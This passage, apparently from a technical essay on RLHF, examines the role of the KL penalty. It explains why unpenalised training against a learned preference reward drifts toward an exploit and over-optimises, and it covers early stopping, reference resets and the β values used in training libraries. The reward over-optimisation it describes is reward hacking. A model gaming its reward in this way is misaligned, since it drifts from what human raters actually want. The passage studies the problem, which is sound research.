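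A run without a KL penalty need not go to the far end of this range. Under the natural gradient, equally rewarded answers keep their relative probabilities, so the run approaches π_c, the always-correct policy nearest to the starting policy. It stops there because no response has an advantage when all are correct. Ordinary gradients favour the more common correct answers and end up further from the starting policy. The fact that unpenalised runs can stay close to where they started may partly explain why DAPO left most next-token distributions almost unchanged, although its clip also mattered.

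A learned preference reward has no such stopping point, because its scores are graded and another response nearly always scores a little higher. Under the natural gradient, an unpenalised run passes through the tilted policies for smaller and smaller β, and in the three-response example it would reach the exploit. Experiments support this. Coste and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty over-optimised even with a conservative ensemble, and in Moskovitz and colleagues' unpenalised runs the gold score fell once the divergence grew large enough.

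A developer could instead stop training early, which gave the same gold reward as the penalty in Gao and colleagues' one comparison. But deciding when to stop requires measuring the gold reward during training, which in practice means paying for new human judgements. A developer can apply a penalty without those judgements, but still needs them to choose β well.

Resetting the reference model during training is a compromise between keeping the KL penalty and dropping it. Ackermann and colleagues got mixed results with learned rewards, and those results give no general reason to prefer resets to a well-chosen fixed penalty.

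Training code suggests that the KL penalty is still used, but in a simpler form than at first. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* traces the change from the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to adjust β. The TRL library included a version of that controller until a rewrite removed it. Open-instruct, another open-source training library, uses a constant β of 0.05 and puts the penalty directly in the loss. This β is 2.5 times InstructGPT's, but InstructGPT put the penalty in the reward, so the two values don't show which recipe restrains its policy more.
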